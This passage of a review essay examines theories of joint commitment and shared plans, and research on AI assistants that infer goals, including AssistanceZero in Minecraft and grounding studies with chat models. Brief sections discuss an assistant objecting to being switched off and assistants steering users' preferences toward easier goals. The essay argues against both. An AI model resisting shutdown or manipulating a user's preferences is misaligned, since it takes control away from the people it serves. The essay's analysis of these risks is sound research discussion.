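That arrangement can fail in several ways, which is why Levesque and colleagues argue that individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the other driver lives, he can speed off. If the follower recognises his own neighbourhood, he can pull over to enjoy the view. Even considerate drivers can misread each other. When the leader makes an odd turn, the follower may think the leader has given up. When the follower stops because of a fault in his car, the leader may think the follower now knows the way.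 The follower may even be afraid to stop for this reason.

Their solution starts with one person's goals. Someone has a persistent goal p if they believe p is not yet true, want it to become true, and keep wanting it until they believe it is true or never will be. They can also drop the goal if their reason for it disappears.

The obvious version for two people, which replaces "believe" with "mutually believe", fails when one partner privately discovers that p is impossible. That partner can't go on wanting p, but under this definition both should still want it because they don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible.

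Levesque and colleagues therefore define a weaker state. A partner has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- they don't believe that p is true yet, and want it to become true;
- they believe that p is true, and want both partners to believe this mutually;
- they believe that p will never be true, and want both partners to believe that mutually.

Two partners have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if they mutually believe that p is not yet true and that they both want it to be true. They must also continue to mutually believe that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

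The duty to tell follows from this definition. A driver who learns the way home stops wanting to follow, but he gains a new persistent goal, to let the leader know. Until the follower signals, the leader can assume that he is still behind. Each driver can keep going when he is confused because the other will tell him if he is wasting his time.

Under the definition, a partner may stop only when the goal has been achieved, is impossible or the reason for it no longer holds. A bored partner may not quit, even after announcing it. Partners who want to be able to stop more easily have to make that part of the reason, for instance by agreeing to work until six o'clock.

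The definition also assumes that partners can always reach the right mutual belief, which the two generals could not do. Common p-belief would be a more practical standard, since a single message that someone is stopping could be enough to establish it.

### Plans with gaps in them

A joint persistent goal specifies when partners may stop, but says little about how they divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, deal with this in a theory called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. They need:

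- a recipe for dinner that both believe in, which may be incomplete;
- an intention on each side that the dinner gets made;
- an intention on each side that the other succeeds at their part;
- individual plans for the appetizer and the lasagna, and a shared plan for the dessert.

Kate needs to know whether Dan will use the only large pan, but not how he layers his lasagna.

The third requirement was missing from an earlier version of the theory. Grosz and Kraus add it by distinguishing between intending to do something and intending that something happen. Kate can intend to make only her own dish, and she has to believe that she can make it. She can also intend that Dan succeed with the lasagna. That intention gives her a reason to leave him the pan, help him if he gets stuck and tell him if she is running late, though it doesn't directly commit her to cooking the lasagna.

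Because the players share the reward, an assistance game also gives Ben a reason to help Ana succeed. It handles unfinished plans less well than SharedPlans, in which Kate can decide to make mushroom puffs before she has a recipe, and a complete plan can become partial again when something goes wrong. Grosz and Kraus specify what the partners must believe and intend, but leave open how the partners choose a recipe or settle a disagreement. They expect designers to supply much of the reasoning.

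### What children do when a partner stops

If commitment is part of acting together, people should object when a partner stops. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello tested this in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006) with 32 children, half 18 months old and half 24 months old. An adult played four games with each child. In one, a player had to push up a cylinder and hold it there while the other took out a toy. In another, the players bounced a block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless both held it. Once a game was going, the adult sometimes stopped for 15 seconds and just looked at the child.

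| What the child mostly did | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to bring the adult back | 22% | 38% |
| Tried to do it alone | 29% | 22% |
| Waited, ready to continue | 26% | 22% |
| Left or played at something else | 23% | 17% |

The differences between the ages could be due to chance. Every child pointed, spoke or pushed the equipment towards the adult at least once, and they did one of these things in about 60% of the interruptions. They also seemed to enjoy more than the prize, since 30 of the 32 tried to put a toy back after getting it out.

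Three young chimpanzees played adapted versions of the games with a familiar keeper. None tried to get the keeper to resume. Warneken and colleagues take the contrast as evidence for a uniquely human form of cooperation. But three animals is a very small sample, and a later paper from the same group acknowledges that other researchers have seen some primates try to restart a social activity.

A simpler explanation is that a child who needs someone to hold up a cylinder may want the adult back just as she would want a dropped tool back. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, tested this by including two games that a child could physically play alone, such as rolling toy trains down parallel ramps. They also varied whether the adult stopped playing by accident or on purpose. For example, she either knocked her train to the floor with a "whoops"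 or put it there deliberately and said "Well, no".

In the first experiment, 24 children aged 27 months encouraged the adult in 34% of interruptions when they needed her and 31% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They encouraged her more when she was unable to continue (39%) than when she was unwilling (26%). This is hard to explain if they saw her as a tool, because she would be equally useless as a tool in both cases.

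Such encouragement is weaker evidence for Gilbert's joint commitment, because a child might encourage someone who has dropped a train because she looks as if she needs help. On Gilbert's account, the unwilling partner is the one who deserves a rebuke, but these percentages leave out protests. Warneken and colleagues describe earlier experiments with three-year-olds that provide better evidence. Those children kept working until both partners had received their rewards, even if one got hers first. If they had explicitly agreed to play, they also tended to acknowledge that they were leaving, or even apologise.

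### A partner who quits without a word

Ana is halfway through building the front wall of a house when her phone rings, and she loses interest in the house. The standard game can't represent this change because its goal parameter is fixed, so an assistant has to interpret her stillness as the behaviour of someone who still wants a house. The robot that took a human's waiting as a sign of wanting soup would have drawn the same conclusion if the human had left the kitchen.

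A designer can repair this by adding a hidden variable for whether Ana is still interested. Suppose she gives up one time in ten. If she is still building, she pauses on one turn in five, and if she has given up, she never moves again. The table gives the probability that she has given up after a run of silent turns, depending on how reliably she announces it:

| Silent turns in a row | She never announces it | She announces it nine times in ten | She always announces it |
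|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | 58% | 0% |

If each new block earns a point when she still wants the house and loses one when she doesn't, Ben should stop once the probability that she no longer wants it passes 50%. Without announcements, he stops after her second pause, although she may only be thinking. If she always announces that she is leaving, he can keep building through any pause, and the duty to tell has the same effect in the convoy example.

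The shared reward can give Ana a reason to tell Ben that she no longer wants the blocks. If she walks off in silence, he keeps placing them, and they both lose points. They lose more if he relies on her to announce the change, because he then continues for longer. So this part of commitment, telling a partner that you have dropped a goal, can emerge from optimal play if the model allows goals to lapse.

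But if the leftover blocks don't bother Ana, the reward gives her no reason to save Ben an afternoon's work. She would owe a human partner that much on almost any view of cooperation, but whether she would owe it to software is a separate question.

The assistant can also be the one that stops, perhaps because it finds that the blocks won't reach the roof. In the standard game, Ana would see this too. When she can't, an optimal assistant may reveal the failure because the information is useful to the pair, as the software installer does in Emmons and colleagues' example.

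A duty to tell a partner that you are stopping differs from a penalty for stopping silently. If a designer deducts two points for stopping silently, an assistant that saves three points by doing so will stop silently. A partner with a joint persistent goal would still have to tell the other partner. The designer can get closer to this duty by ruling out policies that stop without a message, but that constraint doesn't come from the shared reward.

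### A builder who finds the design while building

Ana may not know whether she wants a window until she sees the wall. Planners in Bratman's theory often leave such details undecided. In an assistance game, however, the goal parameter gives a value to every possible house, and Ana knows this parameter before anyone places a block.

Chan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2019 with the assistive multi-armed bandit. A bandit problem is like facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and having to play them to learn which is best. In the assistive version, the human learns from the payouts, while the robot sees the human's choices but not the payouts. They found that a person who learns better alone doesn't always do better with the robot's help, because the robot may learn more from the choices of someone who learns less well alone.

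Suppose Ben puts in trial windows for Ana. She likes a round one 60% of the time and a square one 40% of the time, but neither of them knows this. She follows a crude rule of asking for the same kind again after a window she likes and the other kind after one she dislikes. If she always gets what she asks for, 60% of her windows end up round and she likes 52% of them overall. But Ben can tell from each request whether she liked the last window. He can keep count and eventually build nearly all round ones, of which she will like 60%. If Ana kept count herself and asked for whichever kind she had liked more often so far, she would do better without Ben's help, but he would learn less from each request.

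This handles a builder who discovers what she likes, as long as what she likes stays the same. But people also change their minds, and their helpers can be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the human's preferences as part of the changing state of the world, so the assistant's actions can affect those preferences.

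If Ana's preferences can change, someone has to decide which of them count. Say she now values a house with a door at 6 points and a plain box at 0. If Ben keeps showing her neat boxes, she will come to value a box at 10 points. An assistant that aims to satisfy her final preferences should therefore show her boxes. One that aims to satisfy her original preferences will leave her taste alone, but it will also refuse to add the window she wants after seeing the wall.

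Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the assistant should aim for. Each either permits influence that people would not want or makes the assistant too cautious to be much use. They also show that methods that assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward an assistant for changing them. Leaving preference change out of the usual game therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

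### Whose house is it?

Suppose Ben now has a design of his own. Ana wants to paint the house green and Ben wants to paint it purple. Each gives 10 points to their own colour, nothing to the other's and 6 to white. If they maximise the sum of their points, they should choose white, which scores 12 against 10 for either of the others. But if Ana's points count double, green scores 20, white 18 and purple 10. The best colour therefore depends on the weights, which the players need to settle before they add up the points.

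Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to a robot that serves several people with competing objectives. Such a robot would need weights like these, but it would still have no design of its own. The extension therefore covers a robot that helps Ana and Ben decide, but it doesn't cover Ben, who does have a design of his own.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a puzzle about how two people could decide such a thing together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, I can intend only what I take to be up to me. If I intend that we paint the house green, I am treating the colour as mine to settle, but if we are doing this together, you have a say as well. Velleman answers that each person settles the matter on condition that the other does the same. Critics worry that two such conditional intentions might settle nothing, because each depends on the other.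 Bratman instead answers that I can intend that we do something if I can reasonably expect you to go along, much as I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I can expect sunshine.

Ann and Burton avoid the problem in practice by taking one piece at a time. Ann proposes the crosspiece, and Burton's agreement makes it a joint decision. In Bratman's account, two people can act together for quite different reasons, and their shared intention gives them a framework for bargaining over the details.

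In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (2020), Tang, Stacy and colleagues propose a different kind of model, in which each partner imagines the pair as a single agent called "We". Neither partner has to know the goal at the start. Each infers what We seems to want from what both partners do, and then does their own part to achieve it.

Suppose Ana and Ben don't mind whether the door goes on the left or the right. Both start with a probability of one half that We want the left. A partner would make a move that suits the left 60% of the time if We wanted the left, and 40% of the time if We wanted the right. Ana happens to make a move that suits the left, so both now give the left a probability of 0.6. This makes Ben more likely to build for the left himself. After four such moves in a row, the probability is 0.84, and they have come to share a goal that neither had at the start.

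In this model, a partner's own moves count as evidence about what the pair wants. This lets two undecided people get started, but it is awkward for an assistant. If Ana makes one move that suits the left and Ben makes two that suit the right, both will assign a probability of 0.6 to the claim that We want the right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' instruction-following assistant avoids this because it doesn't treat its own moves as evidence.

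### Why the assistant gets no vote

The game is one-sided mainly because the goal should be the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it with the economic problem of getting an employee to act in an employer's interest. Employees have desires of their own, so the employer has to offer incentives. A robot need not have such desires, so the only difficulty is that it doesn't know what the human wants. On this view, it would be strange to give the robot its own colour preference, because Ana would then have to bargain with it.

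The rules that protect human partners from each other could be dangerous in an assistant. If Gilbert is right that a joint commitment ends only when everyone agrees, an assistant that was a full partner would have the standing to object when Ana wanted to stop. But people ought to be able to switch off a machine they own without its agreement. Carroll and colleagues' problem is another reason for concern, since an assistant with a say over goals has more opportunities to steer them.

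This asymmetry also doesn't make assistance a defective kind of teamwork. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. He sets aside orchestras with conductors and school trips led by teachers, although such groups obviously cooperate. Smith (2014) notes that Bratman's later book keeps this restriction. An assistant that doesn't fit the theory may still be cooperating, as an orchestra does with its conductor.

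A partner can do much of what people want from it without having equal authority. According to joint activity theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed partly from Clark's work, team members need common ground and the ability to predict and redirect one another. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of eight qualities from this tradition to develop a questionnaire about AI partners. Among other things, a good partner makes its state and intentions visible, signals problems, knows its own limits and responds to direction, and it can do all of this without a say in the design.

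Attig and colleagues also measure a more demanding feeling, that the person and the AI are a team. In their account, teammates support each other and put aside personal goals that would interfere. An assistant without goals of its own has nothing to put aside, so only the human would have to give anything up. Some people may like working that way, but it is probably too much to ask of everyone who wants help with a wall.

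Commitment can be one-sided too. A designer could give the assistant the convoy driver's duty to tell its partner if it stops working, and leave Ana free to walk away. She would know that a silent assistant was still working, and the assistant would estimate from her pauses whether she was still interested. This would keep the most useful part of the joint persistent goal without placing Ana under any obligation to the assistant.

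The defence is much less convincing as an argument for a fixed goal parameter. The game assumes both that Ana has authority over the goal and that she knows what it is from the start. The reasons above support only the first assumption. For example, a client usually has the final say over her house, but she usually also needs an architect to show her what she could have.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that people may be unable to rank some values against each other. Ana might want both privacy and light, but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. They propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role, such as that of an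 assistant, and that the system should follow those standards instead. For a builder, the standards might include warning the client about a weak wall and not talking her into the design that is easiest to build.

Such standards could cover the duty to tell and the limits on steering, which are awkward to express as points. But the people affected have to agree on the standards, and an assistant still has to work out what Ana wants to follow them. A rule against manipulation doesn't determine how many windows Ben should show her, or in what order. Ana can refuse every window he proposes, but she can't choose one that he leaves out and she doesn't think of herself.

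## What happened when people built houses with an assistant trained in such a game?

In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each participant could see a complete blueprint of the house, so they didn't have to discover what they wanted. Only the assistant had to infer the plan, as in any assistance game. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

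The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break one, but has no action for sending a message. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment.

The houses come from *CraftAssist*, a collection of 2,586 houses that people built in Minecraft. Its creators released it to help others develop assistants that take spoken or written instructions. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing.

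The edit distance is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the present blocks into the planned house. Each block placed or removed earns one point if it reduces this distance and loses one point if it increases it. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a block is surplus, breaking it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Some work, such as digging out a foundation that the person has already outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, but the final decorations require a lot.

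### Predicting the house, then choosing a move

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it brings. Most of the assistant's early placements were wrong, so it learned to place almost nothing. Even after several changes to the method, the best version built only 7% of the house.

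Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the problem of predicting the house from the problem of choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. Each simulation then works as follows:

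1. The program picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the human from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward for both actions from the predicted probability of each block type in each cell.
4. It continues from the resulting position until it reaches one it has not examined, and estimates the reward still to come from there.

During training, the program runs 100 simulations before each move and favours the action it has explored most. The network learns to choose the actions that this search favoured and to predict the human's moves and the blueprint, both of which the training program can look up.

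Predicting each cell separately takes about 11,000 probabilities, whereas a full belief would need one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If Ana's door could be on the left or the right, the assistant can give each gap a probability of one half, but it can't record that there will be exactly one door. This doesn't affect the score for a single block, because the reward counts blocks one at a time. But the network has to learn from practice that once a door appears on the left, a second one on the right becomes unlikely.

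Without a memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing measurable. Switching off the search after training made no difference, and the assistant still built 27% of the house in that test. The search seems to be useful mainly for training the assistant.

### Choosing a human to practise with

The assistant needs far more practice games than people could play with it, so it trains with a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing a total of 18 games. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

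They compared eight human models of three kinds. Two pursued only the reward. Three imitated the recorded players. The other three combined imitation with search, looking for rewarding moves among those a person would be likely to make. The table shows the two reward-seeking models and the versions of the others that used all 18 games. The middle column shows the typical probability each model gave to what people actually did when building alone, calculated from the reported prediction errors.

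| Human model | Typical probability of people's real actions | House complete after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO | 1 in 200,000 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 1 in 900 | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 14% | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward-seeking models build much faster than people and predict them badly. The imitators predict people best, but their small errors accumulate and slow them down. Adding search brings their speed close to that of real people and reduces their accuracy only slightly.

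Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with models that used imitation and search did best. This would be expected if an assistant learns to interpret its partner's moves. An assistant trained over thousands of games with a fast and nearly flawless builder would have learned little about how to interpret someone who hesitates or puts a block in the wrong place.

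The formal definition is simpler than any of this, since the human's policy depends only on the current state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to show that some optimal policy has this form, but in the cited paper's corollary the policy also depends on the assistant's belief.

The difference matters for corrections. Suppose Ana has just broken one surplus block on top of a wall. If Ben has understood, she can start on the roof; if he hasn't, she should break another. The wall looks the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the blocks and the blueprint can't distinguish them.

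The imitation models were less restricted than the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with a memory of earlier moves predicted people better than one without. The advantage was larger when people built alone (15% against 12%) than when they had an assistant (14% against 12%). Some of it may come from people keeping track of what their assistant has understood, but much of it must come from something else, such as personal habits or differences in skill.

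The search in the chosen human model also assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so it never takes into account that breaking a block would teach the assistant something. Any teaching the model does comes from imitating the nine games in which people had help. In the terms used for the two-shape task, the assistant practised mainly with a human who works alone.

### How much did it help?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation, which they designed to resemble the early stages of training a chatbot. The first learned to predict the human's next move from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. All three then worked with the same simulated human on houses they had not seen before:

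| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks placed or broken by the human |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 |
| Predicts the human's moves | 2% | 240 |
| Copies an expert assistant | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human needed 27% fewer actions, and the pair completed slightly more of the house. AssistanceZero clearly outperformed the imitators, but the expert's help came from only nine games, so the comparison doesn't show how well imitation would work with plenty of expert data. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the later stage of chatbot training, in which people rate the assistant's responses. Over half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and a single step to the left would be hard for anyone to rate.

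Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the expert-copying assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants to balance the effect of practice, and none of them knew which assistant they had.

Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the expert-copying assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. This is good evidence that training with a simulated human carried over to real people, which had been an open question for assistance games of this size. The action count leaves out some of the participants' effort, such as watching the assistant for mistakes.

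### One broken block as a repair

A clip on the project page of Laidlaw and colleagues shows the overbuilt wall that the assistant helped to lower after the person broke a single block. Participants said they were impressed by how the assistant learned from such corrections. They mentioned that it would sometimes remove several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

A single broken block can be enough evidence, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the assistant has built a wall four blocks high and assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person wanting that height and 0.3 to their wanting three. Someone who wanted three would break a block in the top row on one move in ten, while someone who wanted four would do so by mistake on one move in a hundred. After one break, the probability of three rises to 0.81, and removing another block from the row is worth 0.62 points on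 average. After a second break, the probability of three rises to 0.98.

The person could also have broken the block to make a notch in the wall. The assistant can only infer from the houses it practised with that level walls are more common. This experience partly serves as common ground, because the person presumably also expects walls to be level and doesn't think it necessary to break the whole row.

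The person and the assistant divide the work of repair much as people do in conversation. The person notices the problem and starts the repair, but the assistant, which made the mistake, does most of the fixing. The person corrects one specific block and leaves the assistant to work out how far the mistake extends.

The person also gets evidence that the assistant has understood. When the assistant breaks a second block from the same row, it has taken a relevant next step, and the person can move on to something else. If it goes too far and starts on the row below, the person can put a block back. Both partners can see the wall, so neither needs to say anything.

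But the assistant breaks the second block to earn a point, not to show that it has understood. It would do the same if the person could not see it, whereas the Lego builders held up blocks only when the director was watching. It also can't ask "the whole row?" before it acts. It could break one more block and pause, and a person might well take that as a question. But it would have had little chance to learn this in training, because the simulated human plans as if its partner were inactive.

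It is hard to say how reliable these repairs are, because Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from a broken block. Their evidence for the repairs is a clip and participants' comments.

### What would talking have added?

The human expert scored 0.9 points higher than AssistanceZero, although neither had seen the houses and neither could send messages. The expert may have been better at building or had a better idea of what houses look like. The expert may also have been better at recognising when the person was trying to show something, and at making their own intentions obvious. These differences all occurred together, and only one expert took part, so the ratings can't separate skill from communication. One way to find out would be to stop recorded games halfway and ask both the expert and the assistant to predict the remaining blocks.

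The study also can't show how much either helper would have gained from conversation. The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus uses a grid of similar size and contains plenty of dialogue, but *MDC-R* notes that the directors in that corpus could not touch the blocks, so they had to describe everything in words. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people could always build the next part themselves. Talking might therefore have added less, although someone who could type "walls three high" might never have had to correct the wall.

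The blueprint also made corrections easier. Participants could display it over the game to see exactly which blocks were wrong, and they had already built the same house once for practice. People who are still deciding what they want will break blocks for other reasons, such as to see how the wall looks without them, and an assistant that breaks the rest for them would be a nuisance.

### From blocks to chat

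In a summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues write that their approach encourages an assistant to communicate carefully. In Minecraft it could communicate only by building, so they propose an assistance game for chatbots in which the actions are messages. The goal would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the human, possibly after training on real conversations, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also have less reason to deceive the user, because misleading the simulated human would not change the verdict of a judge that has the task description.

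As in Minecraft, how well the assistant does depends a lot on the simulated human it was trained with. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small chat assistants with different simulated users, using judges who could see the hidden intention. They then had 283 people work on pieces of writing with the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons with it. The assistant trained with a model of users that had itself been trained on real users' messages won 58%.

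By the judges' scores, the first assistant had improved a great deal when it worked with its own simulated user, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users leave things out and rephrase confusingly. A larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger model trained on real messages did.

A cooperative simulated user can also lead an assistant to ask worse questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. Each time, the simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal, so the agent didn't need to ask specific questions. The researchers replaced this simulated user with a stricter one during training.

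In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues define a conversational assistance game much like the one Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind, but argue that AssistanceZero can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language. Their assistant keeps a few written guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the likely answers, and it asks only if they seem worth the user's effort.

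In a test with household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer afterwards, and their assistant then asked less and relied more on corrections. By the same reasoning, a building assistant would build the wall first and let the person break a block, as long as mistakes are easy to undo. But the method looks only one step ahead, and nobody has tested it with real users.

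Other researchers have also used learning from actions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train language models to propose goals that would explain what a person has done so far. Unlike AssistanceZero, this training doesn't require the real goal, which would be useful wherever nobody has a blueprint. They report that MindZero also helped real people in real time. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and is retrained on recordings of its user's games. This could let it learn one person's habits, though the company gives no results.

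*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. Programmers preferred this assistant to a baseline. In Minecraft, such an assistant might finish the foundation and leave the height of the walls to the person.

The assumption of a fixed blueprint is harder to remove. In an example from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then decides on a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions only when asked that it must contain no dairy. The paper replaces the single goal parameter with a set of written goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. A language model proposes new goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks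 the rest. This is closer to how people plan a cake or a house, but it loses the original game's guarantees, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that their assistant's policy is optimal.

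## How well do language models ground and repair with people?

Before Ben could ask "the door?", he had to notice that he might have misunderstood Ana. A language model can easily write such a question, but it is harder for it to do so at the right moment, act on the answer and still take it into account ten minutes later.

Early chatbots seldom asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or trying to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their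 messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5 when playing the teacher.

Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of this gap to preference training, which teaches a model to write the replies that raters prefer. A rater who compares single replies may well find an answer more helpful than a question. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training cut one open model's follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of its messages. Its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, but their placement matched people's less closely. The margins of error overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

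When prompted to ground more, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions more often than people did (in 42% of its messages, compared with 28%), and the timing of its clarification questions matched people's no better than chance.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in logs of people using chatbots. The models started clarifications and other grounding steps far less often than people did, and conversations in which grounding failed early tended to go badly later. From the logs, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, some of which call for no grounding.

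### Four-piece puzzles with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues tested their February 2026 benchmark on 40 people, who each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 in a typed chat. The director saw a pattern of four pieces. The builder had to find those pieces among 24, many of which looked alike, and put them in the right places. Half the participants were directors and half were builders, and GPT-4.1 took the other role.

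In half of the pairs, the director received a picture of the builder's work whenever the builder sent a message. After a practice puzzle, each pair solved four more with the same pieces in new arrangements, so they could reuse names that had worked.

| | Pairs of people in earlier studies | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes when the director can't see the work | Lego pairs made hardly any more | More than with a shared view |
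| Accuracy with practice | Tower-building pairs went from 74% to 98% correct | No reliable change |
| Words when the director can't see the work | Lego pairs used twice as many | About the same as with a shared view |
| Clarifications and repairs when the director can't see the work | Puzzle pairs asked for clarification more often | Fewer than with a shared view |
| Length of the director's messages over time | Fell steadily | Fell for human directors only with a shared view, and for GPT-4.1 only without one |
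| Names for the pieces | Partners settled on short names together | Few shared names, though people adopted the model's piece numbers |

People who can't see each other's work usually talk until they are fairly sure they agree. But in these puzzles, both partners asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections, and builders often just typed "done". The pairs had less evidence that anything was wrong, and they didn't look for it.

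Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked fewer questions over time because the model did so little with them. In one chat log, a human builder whose work was hidden from GPT-4.1 asked it whether a piece was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the builder's progress, then moved on to the next piece. A human director could have asked the builder to describe what was on the board.

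Corrections didn't last either. One director asked for a cream piece with horizontal lines and then had to tell GPT-4.1 to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the director asked for the same piece, GPT-4.1 placed it the old way round, and the director had to repeat the correction. The pattern had changed, so the correction didn't necessarily still apply, but GPT-4.1 could have asked the director which way the piece should face.

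The piece numbers are the clearest example of a convention in the study. GPT-4.1 needed a number for each piece to write the command that moved it, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some directors then switched to instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This saved them typing, but they had to remember the numbers or ask for a list, and the model kept writing full descriptions. By contrast, both partners saved effort when the tangram builders helped choose a name.

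The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs for comparison. The human results in the table come mostly from people who were speaking, often with a live view, so some of the differences could be due to typing or to a picture that arrived only with each message.

### Baskets without names

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did include human pairs who typed. The experiment used the tangram task, but with pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. The director described the baskets in order, the builder picked them out of a set of 16, and the two could exchange as many messages as they liked. Each pair did this four times. The model was GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

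| Director | Builder | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1 point, which could be chance |

The human pairs behaved much like the tangram pairs. They needed fewer words and turns with each round, and by the third round one pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Another director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". People can evidently establish common ground while typing, so typing is unlikely to be the main reason for the trouble with GPT-4.1.

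As a director, GPT-5.2 gave long and often accurate descriptions in the first round. In later rounds, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, or added new details to descriptions that had already worked. Human builders who asked it for clarification sometimes gave up. As a builder, it tended to repeat whole descriptions and ask for confirmation whether or not anything was unclear. People who directed it used far more words and turns than people who directed another person.

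Part of the decline may come from switching off the model's reasoning. In follow-up games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was 92% to 100%, compared with 77% without it. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these settings at most twice, though, and the messages were still long. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the last round was 8% to 63%.

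*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found that models can form conventions with each other. In each round of a game, one player described a tangram once, the other chose from ten, and both saw whether the choice was right. Over 50 rounds, human pairs and model pairs became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Pairs of a human and a model did poorly, even when the prompt told the model to write short, humanlike descriptions.

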